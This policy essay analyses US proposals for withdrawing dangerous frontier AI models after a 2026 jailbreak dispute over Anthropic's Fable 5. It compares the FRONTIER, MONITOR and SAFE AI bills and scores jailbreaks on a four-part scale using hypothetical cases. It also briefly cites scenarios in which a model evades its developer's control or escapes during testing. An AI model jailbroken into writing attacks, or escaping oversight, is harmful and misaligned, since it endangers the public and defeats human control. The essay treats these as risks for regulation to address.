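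Some countries may choose a second American supplier. After the order, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses, Gordon reports. A wider American export control could still cut off both suppliers.

Developing a domestic model wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Euronews reported in July that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said in a plenary debate that Europe's dependence was "not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they run on. A French hospital could switch from Claude to a model from France's Mistral, but if it rented that model from an American cloud provider, the US government would still have a way to cut off the hospital's access.

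## What would a lawful and workable withdrawal power look like?

A lawful and workable power would let officials stop a dangerous model within hours, but only if it posed a kind of danger that Congress had defined. Officials would restrict no more of the model than necessary, give their reasons, and defend the order before a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would do much of this. Its worst gap is that a company might have to wait up to 45 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge.

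The June order left most of these points open. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about it, which is posted on Rep. Liccardo's website. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and by what criteria. Under a good law, a developer could answer several of those questions by reading the statute and the order.

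Three of the four signatories soon backed bills. On July 23, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Scott Franklin cosponsored it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ted Lieu unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act the same day. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Some of the July terms may therefore have changed.

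### Which jailbreaks should count?

Anthropic objected in June that acting on every jailbreak would halt all releases, because every model can be jailbroken. A law therefore has to distinguish jailbreaks serious enough to justify withdrawal from the rest.

Anthropic offered a way to do that in its June 30 post. It places minor jailbreaks below narrow and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks unlock only the probably harmless requests that Anthropic's filters block as a precaution. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

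The company also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. Two hypothetical findings illustrate the scale. In the first, a student asks a model to translate an old program into another programming language, and the model points out a bug that its developers fixed years ago. In the second, a paragraph pasted into the chat makes the model write working attacks on power stations, banks and hospitals.

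| Criterion | The student's finding | The pasted paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Low. A cheap older model finds the same bug. | High. No other tool on sale can write these attacks. |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | Low. It works for one kind of task. | High. It works on many targets. |
| Ease of weaponization: how little work turns it into an attack? | Low. An expert would need days, and most targets have the fix. | High. It works on the first try. |
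| Discoverability: how easily can others get the technique? | High. The student posted it online. | High. Someone posted it on a criminal forum. |

On this scale, the pasted paragraph clearly warrants action that night, while the student's finding warrants only a better filter at some point. According to Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding was much closer to the student's on the first criterion.

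Harder cases depend on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic's post gives no rule for that. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. The student's finding might get 1, 1, 1 and 5, for a total of 8. A jailbreak known to one foreign intelligence service that enables one devastating attack on a power grid might get 5 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 10. The totals differ by only two points, though the second finding is far more dangerous. A law would do better to require a high score for capability gain before anyone can withdraw a model, and to use the other three criteria to decide how fast to act.

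Capability gain compares a jailbreak with what people can already get elsewhere. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of either could score low because the other is available. The scale would then become more lenient as more companies sold such models. The remedy would be to evaluate all models against the same standard. In their fifth question, the House members asked whether the Commerce Department had done this.

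A regulated company drafted this scale, and its partners in developing it include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI. They all benefit from a high bar for withdrawal. The post doesn't name a score at which Anthropic would take a model down. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Officials could still use the four criteria, which are sensible, and set the threshold themselves.

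The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a different trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do at least one of these things:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
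- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending" risk, so officials would only have to show that the risk exists now or soon will, not that an attack is about to happen. That is probably the right choice, since waiting for an attack would make the order too late. But the definition could also let an official act on a guess about the next jailbreak.

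The bill is also unclear on the argument that mattered most in June, when Anthropic said that other models could find the same software flaws. The bill counts a model's help only if it "is not publicly available", which seems to favor Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when people can get that information from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Under that wording, showing that a Chinese chatbot gives the same answer might not help Anthropic. Congress should settle this, because almost every dispute over a jailbreak will raise it.

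### Who has to be convinced?

The House members asked for the factual basis of the June order, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of everyone who took part in those evaluations. Kessler told a committee in July that the government had evaluated the risks itself, but he didn't present the results.

The FRONTIER Act has two standards of proof. For a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination". For a final order, he needs a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If he has published methods for judging such risks, his staff must also apply them to the model and attach the result. A Secretary who never publishes any methods never has to attach a technical assessment, which gives him a reason not to publish them. Requiring him to publish methods within, say, six months would fix that.

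The decision would stay with the Commerce Secretary, who made it in June. He would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom he appoints, but wouldn't need that official's agreement. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Moving the power to another department would do little to prevent political misuse, because the president can dismiss either secretary.

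In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the analyst Martijn Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create a separate AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and protections against capture by industry. Critics would say that companies will capture any such agency, or that the White House will politicize it. Rasser replies that what happened in June already looked like capture, because "private, unvalidated corporate claims" determined what the public could use. That is somewhat overstated if the government did its own evaluation, as Kessler testified. But Rasser is right that outsiders could not tell whether officials had tested Amazon's claim or simply believed it.

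Any agency also needs people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

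The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the government. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. This would at least give officials a source other than a rival company's chief executive. But the developer would pay the assessor, as companies pay their auditors, so the bill's conflict-of-interest rules would have to be strong.

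### Time to fix the fault

Two of the twelve questions were about the hours before the June order. The lawmakers asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether officials had asked the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and whether they had told the company what was wrong.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give a developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the fault before issuing a provisional order. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterward. The bill doesn't say how much notice is required, so an official could phone the developer, allow 90 minutes, and plausibly claim to have complied.

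The European Union's usual ten working days would be too long in an emergency, and 90 minutes is too short. A minimum of about 24 hours, with an exception for attacks under way, would give the developer time to reproduce the finding, test it on competing models and propose a temporary fix. A full repair would take longer, so the law should let a company comply with the notice by shutting off the dangerous function while it works on a better fix.

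### Smaller steps than a shutdown

Rasser's main complaint is that the government has only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and private pressure. He calls for "proportionate remedies" between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Officials could have tried at least three such remedies in June.

The government could have asked Anthropic to block one capability. Fable 5 might have refused every request to review or repair code for security flaws, or passed such requests to an older model, while people kept using it for essays and spreadsheets. This option disrupts most users the least, but it relies on filters, and a filter had just failed. Blocking nearly all programming help would be harder to get around but would annoy far more people.

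They could have restricted that capability to verified users, such as security staff at known companies. Lutnick did something similar on June 26, when he let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Verification deters casual criminals and helps investigators trace misuse to a user, but it won't stop an intelligence service that can get into an employee's account.

Officials could also have ordered a short pause. Taking Fable 5 offline for three days would have given them time to run Amazon's prompts on other models and see whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything those models didn't. A pause cuts off every user, but everybody knows when it will end. Congress would need to prevent officials from ordering one pause after another.

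Identity checks are a sensible compromise for a dangerous function, but they make very little sense for a whole chatbot. If 100 million people each spent three minutes photographing a passport, the checks would take five million hours, and if the system wrongly rejected 1% of them, a million legitimate users would lose access. Some people have no passport, and others, such as a dissident asking about censorship, have good reason not to give one to an AI company. The scans would also be valuable to thieves. If only the 1% of users who want advanced security functions had to prove who they are, the checks would take 50,000 hours and wrongly reject 10,000 people.

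The best first response to the bypass Amazon reported was probably to block the function in Fable 5 and let vetted users keep access to Mythos 5. If Anthropic had refused, or if testers had got past the block, a pause would have been much easier to defend.

The FRONTIER Act allows all of these steps. An order can cover "the whole or any part" of a model's use, and can apply to particular people, purposes or ways of getting access. It can also depend on safeguards, so the Secretary could forbid Anthropic to offer Fable 5 without a certain filter. The bill doesn't require him to start with the mildest measure that would work, but he must lift the order for any use that would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. This gives a company a good argument for getting its model's harmless functions back.

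### Ending the order and challenging it

"Until further notice" was probably the worst phrase in Lutnick's letter. The House members asked what criteria he would use to lift the license requirement, how long the decision would take and who would make it.

The FRONTIER Act answers these questions fairly well. Each order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, and so could keep a model off the market for years, but each renewal requires a new finding on current facts.

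Its publication rule requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions for things like trade secrets and national security, and any decision to lift an order. Oddly, he doesn't have to publish provisional orders. If he provisionally withdrew a model and restored it three weeks later, the public would get an official explanation for the restoration but not for the withdrawal. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days.

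The company can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order lapses within a week of his decision unless he replaces it with a final one. He has to share the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he can choose the hearing officer, and his department defends its own decision. Customers have no right to a hearing, even if their business depends on the model.

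No court can review the provisional order until a final one exists, except on certain constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington, DC, can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This improves on export law, which blocks most such challenges. But review could come 45 days into a shutdown, and filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend the order.

The constitutional exception may not help a company that thinks an order punished it for criticizing the president. The exception covers claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. This company would be challenging one use of a valid law, and the wording doesn't clearly let a judge hear that challenge before the final order. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might have to wait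 more than twice as long for similar relief. Courts are reluctant to read laws as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might still find a way to hear the challenge earlier, but Congress could avoid the doubt by letting a judge review any provisional order within a week.

### What the three bills would do

None of the three major frontier AI bills in Congress had passed by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

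| | Stop a model before release? | Act after release? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Only in an emergency | Yes, with the same emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk; 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | A general power to block dangerous models | Private organizations test models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, for "serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators work inside the companies |

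Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Formalizing the practice may be the bill's best feature, because companies could then at least read the rules. Hashim and colleagues don't say how the regulator would revoke an approval, which is the part that matters most for a model people already use.

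The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months. During that time, officials could halt models before the standards for judging them existed, so the emergency provisions would need their own precise trigger.

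The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, it sets no binding federal safety standards. It has lost Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican on any of them.

Another dispute is whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state AI laws.

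Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favors strong regulation, but the criticism illustrates how a company can support a withdrawal power in principle and still prefer a version that officials could rarely use.

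### Why approval is harder to write than withdrawal

The MONITOR and SAFE bills would face legal problems that an emergency power mostly avoids. The first is defining what the regulator is approving. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argued that this difficulty is one reason approval rules fit frontier models poorly. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain its model, connect it to new tools or change its filters every few weeks. Requiring approval for every change would delay repairs too, while requiring it for none would soon leave the approval describing a model that nobody is using. Carpenter and Ezell also stressed how little anyone knows about the size and likelihood of the harms, which makes it hard to say what a test should prove.

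Free speech is another obstacle. A law requiring developers to get permission before publishing model weights would probably need the same safeguards against prior restraint that film censorship did.

Congress also has to define the danger carefully. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes themselves rather than deferring to the agency that enforces them. A phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" would invite years of litigation unless Congress defined it or clearly authorized the regulator to do so.

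Approval is still possible, but these difficulties suggest that Congress should pass a narrow emergency power first. It could write one sooner, and officials will need it even if a licensing system follows.

### Is a new law necessary?

If the law stays as it is, developers will still face the threat of another export control letter, with no definition of danger and almost no appeal. Some people nevertheless think the government already has enough power, or too much. Loesel would rely on voluntary testing, and events in 2026 give that view some support. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, and Anthropic built a new filter within weeks. The administration is also adding requirements without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

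A published export control is a more serious alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use the temporary 0Y521 category, as Mayer Brown suggested, without waiting for Congress. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. The rule described the software's functions and applied to every company that made it. It required a license for every country except Canada and would expire after a year unless officials extended it.

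A similar entry for AI, covering an ability such as writing complete attacks on well-defended systems, would answer the House members' twelfth question, whether Commerce would apply its control generally and through public rulemaking. It would also make favoritism easier to spot. It may be all the government needs to control who receives a copy of a model's weights.

But a published control would work badly as a general withdrawal power. It would still depend on treating the use of a hosted model as an export, and courts could do little to review it. It also couldn't address misuse by an American criminal or a model that escapes during its developer's tests. A published control would have been much fairer than the June letter, but Congress would still have to act before officials could order the appropriate measure for the reason that justifies it.

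### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the July text had been law when Andy Jassy called the Treasury Secretary on June 11.

1. On Friday, June 12, Lutnick would have needed a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's finding, a few software flaws and one demonstration, doesn't come close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He would have had to argue that a worse bypass was likely.
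2. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the fault, or explain in writing why he couldn't. The 90-minute phone call might have been enough.
3. His order would have had to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It could have covered Americans and foreigners alike, so nobody would have needed to argue about whether a chatbot's reply is an export.
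4. By Monday, June 15, Congress would have had a copy.
5. If Anthropic had applied on June 13 to have the order lifted, Lutnick would have had to answer by June 27. If it had also asked for a hearing that day, he could have taken until July 13.
6. Without a final order, the restriction would have expired a week after the hearing decision, so by July 20 at the latest. If Anthropic hadn't asked for a hearing, it could have lasted until July 27. No court could have heard an ordinary challenge before a final order.

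The real order ended on June 30, so under the bill Anthropic might have had its models back only a few days sooner, or no sooner, and still without going before a judge. But Lutnick would have had to state the danger and the remedy in the order, and his case for including Mythos 5 would have looked very weak, since Amazon's bypass concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 didn't have. A company could have objected to a weak order in writing and demanded a written reply within two weeks.

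Lutnick might also have tried to avoid the bill. The bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt to do so. But the June letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter and denied that it was about catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then have had to prove his real reason, using evidence such as David Sacks's public statement that the dispute was about a jailbreak. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the bill's procedures to any order that takes a released model away from its users, whatever reason officials give.
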